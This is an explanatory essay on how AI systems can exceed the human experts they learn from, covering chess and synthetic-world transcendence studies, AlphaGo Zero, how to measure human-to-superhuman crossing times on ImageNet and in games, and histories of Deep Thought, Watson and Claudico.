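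Specialisation works if people mostly write about what they know. A language model that predicts the likely answer to a question about fish is then predicting what a fish expert would write. Cunningham gives everyday examples of this but no measurements, and also gives astrology as a counterexample. People who write about astrology tend to believe in it, and in 2023 GPT-4 would list the characteristics of Virgos as if they were facts. If everyone wrote about everything, the model would learn something like the average opinion and do worse than specialists in their own fields.

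Interpolation means combining what different people know into an answer that none of them has. It works only if the facts fit together in a way that the machine can learn. In a simplified version of Cunningham's example, Ann knows that a coffee, a cake and a juice cost 12 together, and that a coffee and a juice cost 7. Ben knows the same total for all three, and that a coffee and a cake cost 9. Ann can work out that a cake costs 5, and Ben that a juice costs 3, but neither can work out the price of a coffee. A machine trained on both sets of answers can subtract the cake and the juice from the total to find that a coffee costs 4 (12 − 5 − 3).

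In 2023 Cunningham had no clear example of a factual question that a language model could answer but no person could. The closest evidence was that GPT-3 answered questions fairly well in Catalan, which made up only 0.02% of its training text. This suggests that it could express in Catalan things it had learned in other languages.

A machine may also have better priors, which are assumptions made before seeing the evidence about which patterns are likely. In a hypothetical example, a model trained on astronomers' records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. It might then repeat the astronomers' mistaken theory when asked where Venus will be, yet give the right position when asked to continue a list of observations. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people in this way. Older evidence comes from simple problems, where statistical formulas learned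 to predict from a handful of cues better than people did.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but can't put into words. For example, many people can tell that a text is persuasive without being able to write one that is. If a machine learns to predict their reactions, it can search for a text they would find very persuasive. Cunningham cites Stiennon and colleagues, who used people's ratings to train a model that summarises text. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though the human writers may not have been trying to produce what the raters had been told to look for.

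Cunningham thinks that only the super-strong grade, of the four grades of superhuman performance described earlier, requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. There was much less evidence for these three.

### Chess programs that outplayed their teachers

In chess, experimenters can control how good the teachers are. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on game records from Lichess, the website that also supplied Maia's data. The networks learned only to continue the text of a game, without seeing a board or being given the rules. Three networks learned from games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The researchers estimated each network's rating from 300 games against Stockfish.

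The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached around 1500. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence, meaning that a copy does better on average than the best of the experts who produced its data.

The network became better than the players it copied only at a low temperature, with little randomness in its choice of moves. For example, in one position 40% of players might find the best move, while the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move as often as people do, so it finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature close to zero, it nearly always plays the most common move, which here is the best one, as if the players it learned from had voted.

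Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a network can't outperform the best player unless the temperature is lowered. A network that reproduces the players' choices exactly will get their average score, which can't exceed the best player's. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, so it doesn't rule out gains from specialisation.

The improvement came largely from a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment, and if they blunder in different ways, a vote among them avoids most of the blunders.

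The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not become better than the players it copied. Zhang and colleagues suggest that those players' mistakes were too similar. Random errors may roughly explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the gap between 1500 and 2000. To check this, they measured how varied people's moves were in positions that had occurred more than 100 times, and found that variety fell as the rating limit rose. However, such positions come mostly from openings and endgames, and a pattern across three networks is weak support for any explanation.

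Zhang and colleagues say they have evidence only that the copy removed errors, and none of new abstract reasoning. Their result therefore doesn't show that a copy can find ideas beyond those of its teachers.

### Putting together what different experts know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the work to specialisation and interpolation. They call these skill selection and skill generalisation, and they call the removal of noise skill denoising. They invented a world of people, places and other things connected by thousands of facts. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs about this world, and the researchers trained small language models on them. Because the facts were fictional, the models could not have learned them anywhere else.

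In a test of denoising, each expert had the right answer to only 20% of the facts and random wrong answers to the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts got more than 80% of the facts right at a temperature of zero. On a typical fact, about 20 of the experts agreed on the truth while the other 80 were scattered over many different mistakes, so the truth was usually the most common answer. At a temperature of 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

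In the tests of specialisation, each expert was reliable in some areas and unreliable elsewhere, and knew only 1% or 10% of the facts overall. With enough experts, the model still became almost perfectly accurate, and it did better the more the experts kept to their own subjects. Abreu and colleagues also proved that, with two experts, the copy can beat both only if each expert tends to write more on the questions where they are the better of the two.

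Interpolation was much harder. Each test question joined two facts that no single expert knew both of. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another might know where that founder was born. The model had learned nearly all the separate facts, and had been trained on 80,000 joined questions that a single expert could answer. It got 34% of the new questions right, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Rewording the training paragraphs in more varied ways raised its score to 37%.

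Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its score to over 60%. It could then retrieve one expert's fact and then the other's, instead of combining them internally. Modern models routinely work through problems in writing, so this may be the more relevant figure for them. However, an invented world with tidy facts is very different from ordinary text, and the researchers call for tests in more realistic settings.

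### Where copying stops

In all these experiments, the machine learned only from its teachers' answers. Most systems that have gone well beyond human skill also had another source of information about what works.

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries things out and shifts towards whatever earns more reward. For language models, the reward often comes from a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Human ratings are the kind of reward closest to copying. They draw on what people can recognise as well as what they can produce, but they also reward anything that raters wrongly like. An outcome, such as a won game or code that passes its tests, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion in the same way.

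Developers often combine copying with learning from reward. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that methods that treat the expert's behaviour as optimal leave no room for improvement. It proposes learning from imperfect experts, whose recordings are cheaper and easier to get, and using reinforcement learning to surpass them. In *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026), the teacher is a decision model that receives a description of the task in words and chooses every action without seeing the environment or the reward. A second program copies the model's behaviour, then improves on it through reinforcement learning.

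Copying helps in such schemes because a program that starts from random actions may take a long time to earn any reward. But a program that starts by copying may also pick up its teacher's bad habits. Go provided an unusually direct test of how much the human examples helped.

### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround territory. The first versions of DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat leading professionals, began by learning to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that had no human games to learn from. It knew the rules and began by playing at random. Its training repeats a loop:

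1. A neural network looks at a position and gives a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. A search explores how the game might continue, using the network to decide which moves are worth examining. It runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
3. The program chooses its move according to how often the search explored each one. These choices are usually much stronger than the network's own first guesses.
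4. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
5. The researchers adjust the network so that its first guesses move closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

The network still learns by imitation, but it copies a stronger version of itself, which improves whenever the network does. DeepMind (2017), the company's own announcement, gives this as the reason human knowledge no longer limits the program.

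To find out what human examples would have contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design to predict expert moves from games on KGS, a Go server. They compared players based on the two networks:

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength at the start of training | Higher | Lower |
| Predicting professionals' moves | Better | Worse |
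| Strength after 24 hours | Lower | Higher |

The network that had learned from people predicted expert moves better than the other network, but it played Go worse. If the researchers had judged the networks by their predictions, they would have picked the weaker player.

A test of different network designs supported the same conclusion. When AlphaGo used one network both to choose moves and to estimate the winner, instead of two separate networks, it predicted professional moves slightly less accurately. But its playing strength rose by about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Part of that gain came from faster computation.

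Search accounted for much of the final strength. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185. When it played the network's top move without searching, its rating was 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion.

Learning from human examples doesn't prevent a program from becoming superhuman. AlphaGo Master used much the same method as AlphaGo Zero but drew on human games and hand-designed features, and it was far stronger than any professional. It reached 4,858 on the same scale and lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Because Master differed from Zero in more than its use of human games, the match doesn't show how much those games held it back.

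AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. It learned ladders late, although beginners learn these long capturing sequences early. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, but eventually played previously unknown variations more often.

Self-play needs a rule for deciding who won, which a game always has. There is no such rule for judging a radiologist's report or a student essay. For tasks like these, developers have to wait for outcomes, find a partial check, or go back to human opinion.

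### Errors that everyone shares

Without an outside signal, a copy keeps any mistake that all its teachers make. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that if judges share misconceptions about what the evidence is worth, a model of their judgements will weigh it wrongly too.

Suppose each of a group of doctors misses three lesions per photograph on average, and their individual counts also vary randomly around that, with a standard deviation of 4. Calling the shared error b, the random spread σ and the number of doctors n, the mean squared error of their average count is

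b² + σ²/n

For one doctor this is 9 + 16 = 25. For the average of 16 doctors it is 9 + 1 = 10. But even with a thousand doctors it can't fall below 9, because they all miss the same three lesions.

When people choose between options, as in chess, a majority vote can make errors more frequent. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, a network that always plays the most common move will fall into it every time, even though 40% of the players it copies would have avoided it. Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions about a subject. A copy can still give the right answer if those who know better write more about the subject than everyone else. Otherwise the copy keeps the misconception, and a test won't reveal it if the people who wrote the answer key believe it too.

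## How to measure the time between two levels of skill

To measure how long an AI system takes to pass the people it learned from, researchers need a scale of performance, two human levels on that scale, and the date when a machine first reached each level. The crossing time is the difference between the two dates. A different choice of scale, levels or dates can change it by years.

### Two ways to date ImageNet

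For image recognition, AI Impacts used the ImageNet competition's scoring, which allows five guesses per photograph. Nobody had recorded how well beginners do, so the group's researchers tried the task and asked a few friends to join them. The five participants scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%, which is an error rate of 19%. For the upper level, AI Impacts used the practised labeller described earlier, whose error rate was 5.1%.

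In 2012, AlexNet became the first competition entry to beat the median beginner. Microsoft's systems passed the practised labeller in 2015, so AI Impacts put the crossing time at three years.

Asher Ellis, who wrote *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, used much the same contest results and the same labeller but attached different names to the levels:

| | AI Impacts | Ellis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 19% error, the median of five untrained people (2012) | About 10% error, twice the labeller's rate (2013) |
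| 5.1% error, the practised labeller | Trained human, also treated as the superhuman threshold (2015) | Average human (2015) |
| Superhuman | As above (2015) | About 2.5% error, half the labeller's rate (2017) |
| Beginner to superhuman | 3 years | 4 years |

AI Impacts measured the performance of only five beginners, while Ellis set the beginner level by a rule of thumb, "twice the labeller's rate" of error. Applied strictly, that rule would move Ellis's beginner date to 2014, because the best system of 2013 had an error rate of 11.7%. Neither source shows when machines became better than the best person. AI Impacts says it doesn't know what a talented and highly trained person could achieve, because sorting ImageNet photographs isn't a popular activity.

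### Which person, and which test

The date when AI systems passed beginners depends heavily on which beginner counts. The weakest of the five beginners had an error rate of 26%, which the 2011 competition winner narrowly beat with 25.8%. The strongest had an error rate of 11%, which no winner beat until 2014. The time AI systems took to go from beginner level to that of a practised labeller could therefore be anywhere from one to four years.

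The choice of upper level matters even more. Here the starting point is always AlexNet in 2012:

| Upper human level | Human error | System that passed it | Years after 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labeller who practised on 100 photographs | 12.0% | 2013 winner, 11.7% | 1 |
| Labeller who practised on 500 photographs | 5.1% | Microsoft, 4.94% | 3 |
| Either of those two labellers being right | 2.4% | 2017 winner, 2.25% | 5 |
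| Best of five trained people, with corrected labels | 2.6% | ViT-3B, 2.2% | 10 |

The competition's organisers calculated the 2.4% error rate to approximate an "optimistic" human (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). It comes from only 204 photographs, which were probably easier than average, since GoogLeNet's error rate on them was 4.9% instead of its usual 6.7%. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) describes the system that achieved an error rate below 2.4%.

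The last row allows one guess per photograph instead of five, and its date is when Vasudevan and colleagues made their comparison. Shankar and colleagues had already judged the best 2020 models to be on par with the same person. The best model in their experiment also scored just below the median of the five people (95.5% against 95.7%), so a researcher who wanted to date the "typical trained human" level instead of the "best trained human" level could reasonably choose 2020.

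Even that date would have been later with a different set of photographs, because the best model scored lower than any of the five people on ImageNetV2. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which announced Microsoft's 4.94% result, also warned that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognise easily. A system can therefore succeed on a test long before it is useful in a clinic or on a road, as the sections on medicine and driving describe.

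### Gap divided by rate

A simple model helps to compare crossings:

crossing time = gap between the two levels / rate of progress

The gap and the rate must be in the same units. For games, the usual unit is the Elo point. Players gain points by winning and lose them by losing, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

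E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If A is rated 200 points higher, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, so A should score about 76 out of 100 over 100 games. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91. The expected score depends only on the difference in ratings, so a player rated 1200 has the same expected score against one rated 1000 as a player rated 2800 has against one rated 2600.

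AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a program rated about 800 in 1957, although that rating comes from an unsourced graph. By 2006 the best program had a rating of 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851. The gain was about 2,100 points in 49 years, or 43 a year.

Progress sped up over the period the average covers. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the top program on the main rating list had 1631 points in 1984, so progress was about 31 points a year before 1984 and 58 a year afterwards. The 700 points between an average player (1500) and a professional (2200) would take 23 years at the first rate and 12 at the second.

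The starting level is uncertain too. AI Impacts puts a beginner at 800, while Stafford suggests around 1000 in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. At 43 points a year, that 200-point difference amounts to nearly five years.

### One win, or a higher rating

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, nine years before a program had the higher rating. Using the match as the endpoint gives a crossing time of 40 years instead of 49. AI Impacts uses the later date because a match win doesn't show that the winner is stronger overall.

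The weaker player can win a short match. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 100 points below an opponent has an expected score of 0.36, and if there are no draws, will win at least four games out of six about 13% of the time. A famous match may also be the first one arranged after many years of progress, or the last of several attempts. Ratings draw on far more games, but programs earn most of theirs against other programs, so games against people are needed to link the program and human scales.

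For Go, AI Impacts had no such rating and combined two results. AlphaGo Master beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match in May 2017, and AlphaGo Zero later won 89 of 100 games against Master. By the Elo formula, an 89% score means a lead of about 363 points. Even if Master had been 363 points weaker than Ke Jie, and so likely to win only 11% of games against him, Zero would still have been his equal. So 2017 is a fairly safe date for AI reaching at least Ke Jie's level, provided that an advantage over another program carries over to games against people.

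### Halving the errors

For image recognition, the natural unit is a halving of the error rate. Going from 16% to 8% removes half the remaining errors, and so does going from 4% to 2%, although the second step is only two percentage points. If each halving takes the same time,

crossing time = halving time × log₂(starting error / target error)

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between two error rates is the number of times the error rate halved. AlexNet's error rate was 16.4% in 2012 (15.3% with extra training data). *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported 3.57% in December 2015. The ratio of 16.4 to 3.57 is about 4.6, and log₂ 4.6 is about 2.2, so the error rate halved about 2.2 times in just over three years, or once every 1.4 years or so.

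At that pace, getting from the median beginner's 19% to the practised labeller's 5.1% should take 1.9 halvings, or 2.7 years, which is close to AI Impacts' figure of three years. Each of Ellis's two steps is a single halving and should take 1.4 years, but Ellis counted two years for each. Part of the difference comes from rounding, because the contest ran only once a year.

The halving time was not really constant, however:

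| Contest | Winner's error | Halvings since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 0.13 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 0.65 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 0.49 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 0.81 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 0.90 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.67 |

A forecaster who assumed a halving time of 1.4 years at the end of 2015 would have expected the error rate to reach 2.25% within about a year. It took roughly a year and a half, so the halving time had risen to more than two years.

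Faults in the answer key could explain some of the slowdown, because a better classifier can't remove the errors they cause. If they accounted for one percentage point of the measured error, the removable part would have fallen from 15.4% to 2.57% by 2015, and then to 1.25%. It would have halved about every 1.2 years in the first period and every 1.5 years in the second, so most of the slowdown would disappear. But the organisers estimated that only about 0.3% of the labels were wrong, which leaves most of the slowdown unexplained.

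Percentage points would have been a worse unit, because the error rate fell by about four points a year between 2012 and 2015, and at that rate it would have reached zero before the end of 2016.

### How wide is the human range?

These formulas apply to one task at a time. Forecasters also want to know how long a more general AI system would take to go from ordinary human ability to the best human ability, and they disagree about how far apart those levels are.

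In the 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky contrasts two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. The other includes a mouse and a chimpanzee and continues far beyond any human. On that scale, the village idiot and Einstein are almost in the same place.

The blogger Scott Alexander spells out what this could mean for AI in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. The argument is that human brains are so similar that getting from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's should take little design work, and therefore little time.

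The record for single tasks doesn't support such a short crossing. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reports that chess programs took about forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800 points, and Go programs about 25 years to cover most of the human range. Later summaries by AI Impacts (2020) give more than 30 years for draughts, and about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft.

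AI Impacts acknowledges that most of these are games, and that general intelligence may behave differently from skill at one task. ImageNet took only three years. The measured time again depends on the choice of lower milestone. Alexander once cited Go in support of Yudkowsky, because programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating one of the world's best in about six months.

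### Do large differences in results mean large differences in ability?

AI Impacts also offers evidence that people differ a great deal. Shockley reported in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

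But large differences in results can come from small differences in ability. If a researcher's output depends on ten skills multiplied together, someone who is 26% better at each will produce ten times as much (1.26¹⁰ ≈ 10). A contest with very hard questions also exaggerates differences, because many fairly able people get none of them right.

Training also accounts for some of the variation. On ImageNet, the labeller who practised on 500 photographs made about a quarter as many errors as the median untrained person. At one photograph a minute, that practice would take about eight hours. The comparison is rough because these were different people, but a day or two of practice may close most of a gap that took machines about three years to cross. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how much people's brains differ.

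### Alexander's explanations

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and wanted to reconcile it with the slow crossings. He considered several explanations and had doubts about each:

- Harmful mutations make people vary. AI Impacts had suggested this, but Alexander thought that it left the main puzzle unsolved, because the difference between a mouse and an average person should still be far larger than the difference between that person and Einstein.
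- Brains evolved for other tasks and play chess very inefficiently, like a powerful computer that can only do sums inside a video game. Good players may simply have better access to the brain's power. But driving uses abilities that evolution did equip us with, such as recognising objects and moving around them, and self-driving cars also seemed to be stuck between the worst and best drivers when he wrote.
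- Machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their overall performance falls within the human range. Alexander found it surprising that this should happen so often. One reader replied that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance of winning.
- Humans may be so far beyond other animals that the human range really is wide. If a mouse scored 10 and a chimpanzee 20, an average person might score 100 and Einstein 200.

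Alexander thought the last of these fitted the data best, but the evidence for it depends on the scale. His measure, brain size relative to body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger than the gap between mice and chimpanzees if measured by subtraction (5 against 2), but smaller if measured by division (a factor of 3 against 5). The explanation is also less reassuring than it looks, because if evolution produced such a large increase in a short time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, and AI could then improve quickly.

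### What variation says about engineering

AI Impacts itself warns against inferring much from human variation. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would vary in ability even if the best brain were very hard to improve on. Similarly, breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it.

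The same reasoning weakens Yudkowsky's first step. The similarity of human brains doesn't show that the range of ability is narrow, because similar designs can perform very differently. A brain-dead person's brain may have much the same structure as a healthy one, but engineers who could build something equivalent to the brain-dead one would not necessarily be close to building a healthy one. Runners also have nearly identical body plans, yet the fastest can run a mile about four times as fast as a mediocre runner.

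One attempt to put the gap in engineering units comes from tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). The calculation goes as follows:

1. The number of neurons in the cortex varies between people with a standard deviation of up to 17% of the average.
2. Brain size explains perhaps 5% of the variation in intelligence test results. For neurons to explain all of it, their number would have to vary 1/√0.05, or about 4.5, times as much, giving a standard deviation of 76%.
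3. The highest of 10 billion people would be about 6.5 standard deviations above the average, with 1 + 0.76 × 6.5, or about 6, times the average number of "effective neurons".
4. A language model with 6 times as many parameters needs about 36 times as much computing power to train well, which is about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

The same assumptions fail at the other end of the range, where anyone more than 1.3 standard deviations below the average, about 9% of people, would have a negative number of effective neurons. Readers also pointed out that test publishers adjust scores to fit a bell curve, so the shape of the distribution is weak evidence about any natural unit of intelligence. tickybob presents the calculation as a toy model, and it is too fragile to show that the range is narrow.

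Even with a reliable figure for the gap, the crossing time depends on how quickly developers increase computing power. A 36-fold increase, or about 5.2 doublings, would take 2.6 years if computing power doubled every six months and more than ten years if it doubled every two years.

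## Games: from expert play to beating the champion

Games have the best records for measuring crossing times, because matches have dates and strong players have ratings. The figures for chess and Go in the previous section cover the whole range from beginner to champion. Most rows in this table cover only the last part, from the first result that put a program among experts to the first that put it above the best human players.

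| Game | Expert level | Better than the best people | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draughts | 1952: a program can challenge a respectable amateur | 1994: Chinook beats the second-highest-rated player ever | 42 years |
| Chess | 1988: Deep Thought beats a grandmaster in a tournament | 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov; 2006: a program has a higher rating | 9 or 18 years |
| Limit poker, two players | 2008: Polaris narrowly beats six professionals | 2015: Cepheus plays almost perfectly | 7 years |
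| *Jeopardy!* | Late 2009: Watson is about as accurate as past winners | January 2011: Watson beats two champions | About 1 year |
| No-limit poker, two players | May 2015: Claudico loses to four leading specialists | January 2017: Libratus beats four specialists | 20 months |
| Go | October 2015: AlphaGo beats the European champion | May 2017: AlphaGo Master beats the top-ranked player | 19 months |
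| StarCraft II | December 2018: AlphaStar beats two professionals | No clear date | – |

The draughts interval is much longer partly because it starts from amateur play, and the date of that start is doubtful. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), which relies mostly on Wikipedia, dates beginner-level play to about 1956, four years after a program could supposedly already challenge a respectable amateur.

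### Chess: 1988 to 2006

In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov, the world champion, whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he said. Ten months later Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen at a tournament in California. Its builders, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, reported in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990) that it had a US rating of 2552 by the summer of 1990, in the bottom half of the grandmaster range.

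They also report that an earlier program reached the level of an average tournament player, a rating of about 1500, in 1966, and that others passed 2000 in 1979 and 2200 in 1983. From 1966 to 1990 ratings rose about 44 points a year, almost the same as the 43 a year calculated from AI Impacts' endpoints for 1957 to 2006. At that pace, closing the 350-point gap between a grandmaster rated 2500 and Kasparov's 2851 should have taken about eight years, and the match victory took nine.

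Deep Thought chose its moves by searching. It considered its possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on, gave each final position a score, and worked backwards to find the best first move. Searching one ply deeper, meaning one more move by one player, took about six times as much computing and added roughly 200 rating points. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, used this rule to estimate how fast a machine would have to be to match Kasparov:

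1. Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought in a two-game match in October 1989, when his rating was about 350 points higher.
2. He had studied the machine's earlier games, which could have been worth another 200 points to him. The gap to close was therefore about 550 points.
3. Three more plies would add about 600 points, and would require 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times the speed.
4. Deep Thought examined about 700,000 positions a second, so the new machine would have to examine at least 150 million.

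In 1990 the team planned a machine 1,000 times faster than Deep Thought and hoped it would beat the champion as early as 1992. Hsu had designed Deep Thought's chip, which had 36,000 transistors, in about six months, but its replacement had over a million and took more than three years. By 1995 an interim machine about five times as fast as Deep Thought had come within about 200 points of Kasparov. It had gained about 150 points for a little less than one extra ply, so the rule held up fairly well. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 and beat him in 1997.

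Speed also reduced some errors, but others required changes to how programs searched. A program that stopped searching after eight plies might see that it could win a knight on the eighth but miss that the opponent would win it back on the ninth. This "horizon effect" could make a program throw away its pawns and pieces for no visible reason, which Hsu and colleagues say even the weakest human players don't do. Programmers reduced the problem by making programs follow each series of captures to its end before scoring the position. Deep Thought's team also made it search deeper where a player had only one good reply.

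Positions whose merits emerge slowly were harder to judge. A weak pawn structure may not hurt a player for 30 moves, much further ahead than the machine could search. After working with the interim machine, Hsu and colleagues concluded that they had to build such long-range knowledge into the hardware. The circuits for judging positions took up two-thirds of the new chip and covered features such as pawn structure and king safety. The team gave a figure in rating points for the gain from speed, but not for the gain from this knowledge.

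Some of Deep Thought's judgement came from copying people. It scored positions using about 120 adjustable numbers, which the team set using 900 games by masters. They assumed that the position a master chose was probably better than the alternatives. The resulting scores were about as good as those other academic teams had tuned by hand, but probably worse than those of the best commercial programs. Deep Thought had relatively little chess knowledge built in, but it could outplay excellent players because it searched so far ahead.

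The other endpoint, 2006, is the year a program called Rybka reached 2902 on a rating list. The list covers programs running on ordinary computers, which probably explains much of the nine-year delay after Deep Blue's victory. A rating of 2902 is also a demanding standard, since the human record as of 2020 was 2882, according to AI Impacts.

Progress did not slow down at the human level. By July 2020 the best program on the list was rated 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. The Elo formula gives a player rated 2882 an expected score of about 2% against that program.

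### Watson: 2007 to 2011

*Jeopardy!* is an American television quiz in which three contestants race to buzz in and lose money for wrong answers. In 2007 IBM began work on Watson, a computer system intended to beat the show's best players. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) tracks the system's progress by the share of clues it chose to answer and by its precision, the share of those answers that were right. The figures for human players come from nearly 2,000 past games.

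| | Clues answered | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM's earlier system, only its most confident answers | 5% | 47% |
| IBM's earlier system, every clue | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | About 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | About 85% |
| Typical past winners | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, during 74 wins in a row | 62% | 92% |

Watson had no rivals in these tests, but the human winners could answer only when they beat two other people to the buzzer, so their figures understate how many answers they knew.

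Four people had spent six years on IBM's earlier system, and months of adding published methods to it had barely improved it. In late 2007 the team adopted a new design. For each clue, Watson generated hundreds of possible answers, looked for evidence to support the most promising ones, and used many small programs to score that evidence. It then combined the scores into an estimate of how likely each answer was to be right.

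Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013), in *Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, later measured how much these scoring programs contributed. On 3,508 new clues, the finished system answered 71.1% correctly, compared with 50.0% when all 50 of its evidence scorers were removed. Removing any single scorer lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Watson's improvement therefore came from many scorers that each added a little.

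Throughout the project, the team chose what to work on next by running Watson on thousands of clues, sorting the failures into types, and estimating how much Watson would gain if each type were eliminated. For example, Watson could misidentify which person a clue was asking about if the clue contained both "his" and "her". The team left this problem alone because the estimate showed that such clues were extremely rare, although the problem had looked common.

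Engineers also had to make Watson faster. An early version took two hours to answer one question on a single processor. Spreading the work over about 2,500 processor cores cut this to between three and five seconds. This was deployment engineering in the sense used earlier, because it let Watson compete without improving its answers.

A slide by IBM Research (2010) shows precision curves for eight successive versions of Watson between December 2007 and November 2010. Progress was slowing by 2010, because most of the remaining errors were either very difficult to fix or specific to a few clues. In IBM's results, Watson was performing among past winners by the end of 2009, about a year before its televised match. From the same graph, AI Impacts estimates that Watson took two or three years to go from the level of the weaker winners to beyond the best.

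Some of Watson's errors would have been strange for a person. *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011) describes a clue about something that ended in 1918 and deserved an exclamation mark. The answer was World War I, but Watson answered "a sentence". When the category was "Months of the Year", Watson often failed to name a month, so the engineers added a rule that the answer had to come from a list of the twelve months. Watson then missed a clue about the ninth month of the Muslim calendar, because Ramadan was not on the list.

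The engineers therefore let Watson treat the category as a clue, not a strict rule. That choice led to its best-known mistake, answering "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities" during the televised match. Watson's confidence in that answer was only 14%, and it would normally have stayed silent, but the final question required an answer. Watson had avoided many similar mistakes in public by not answering when its confidence was low.

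Before the match, Watson played two series of practice games against former contestants. A *Jeopardy!* game has three players, so an average contestant would win a third of the time. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014) reports that Watson won 64.4% of the 73 games in the first series. After improvements, it won 70.9% of the 55 games in the second series, played against much stronger players in autumn 2010.

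In the final match, which Ferrucci (2013) dates to 14 January 2011, Watson played Jennings and Brad Rutter, arguably the two best players in the show's history. The match consisted of two games, and the organisers left out questions with pictures or sound. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned that so few games couldn't give a statistically meaningful measure of Watson's ability to answer questions. The practice games are good evidence that Watson was better than strong contestants, but we can be less sure that it was better than Jennings.

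### Poker: 2015 to 2017

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five public ones with the other players. They bet in up to four rounds as the public cards appear. A good player has to bluff, but not so often that opponents can take advantage of it. In the no-limit version, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, so there are far too many possible situations for a computer to work through one by one.

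To build the poker program Claudico, researchers at Carnegie Mellon simplified the game by treating similar hands as identical and allowing only certain bet sizes. A supercomputer spent several months calculating a strategy that would be hard to beat in the simplified game. Claudico then used that strategy in the real game.

In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, Ganzfried (2015), one of Claudico's makers, reports that the program played 80,000 hands against four of the world's leading specialists. To reduce the effect of luck, each hand was also dealt in another room with the two sides' cards swapped. Claudico lost 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory bet, here 100 chips). The loss was statistically significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level.

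This was a smaller margin than in some matches between leading professionals. Doug Polk, one of Claudico's opponents, had once beaten another top player by 24.67 big blinds per 100 hands. That match covered only 15,000 hands, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Claudico was already close to expert level.

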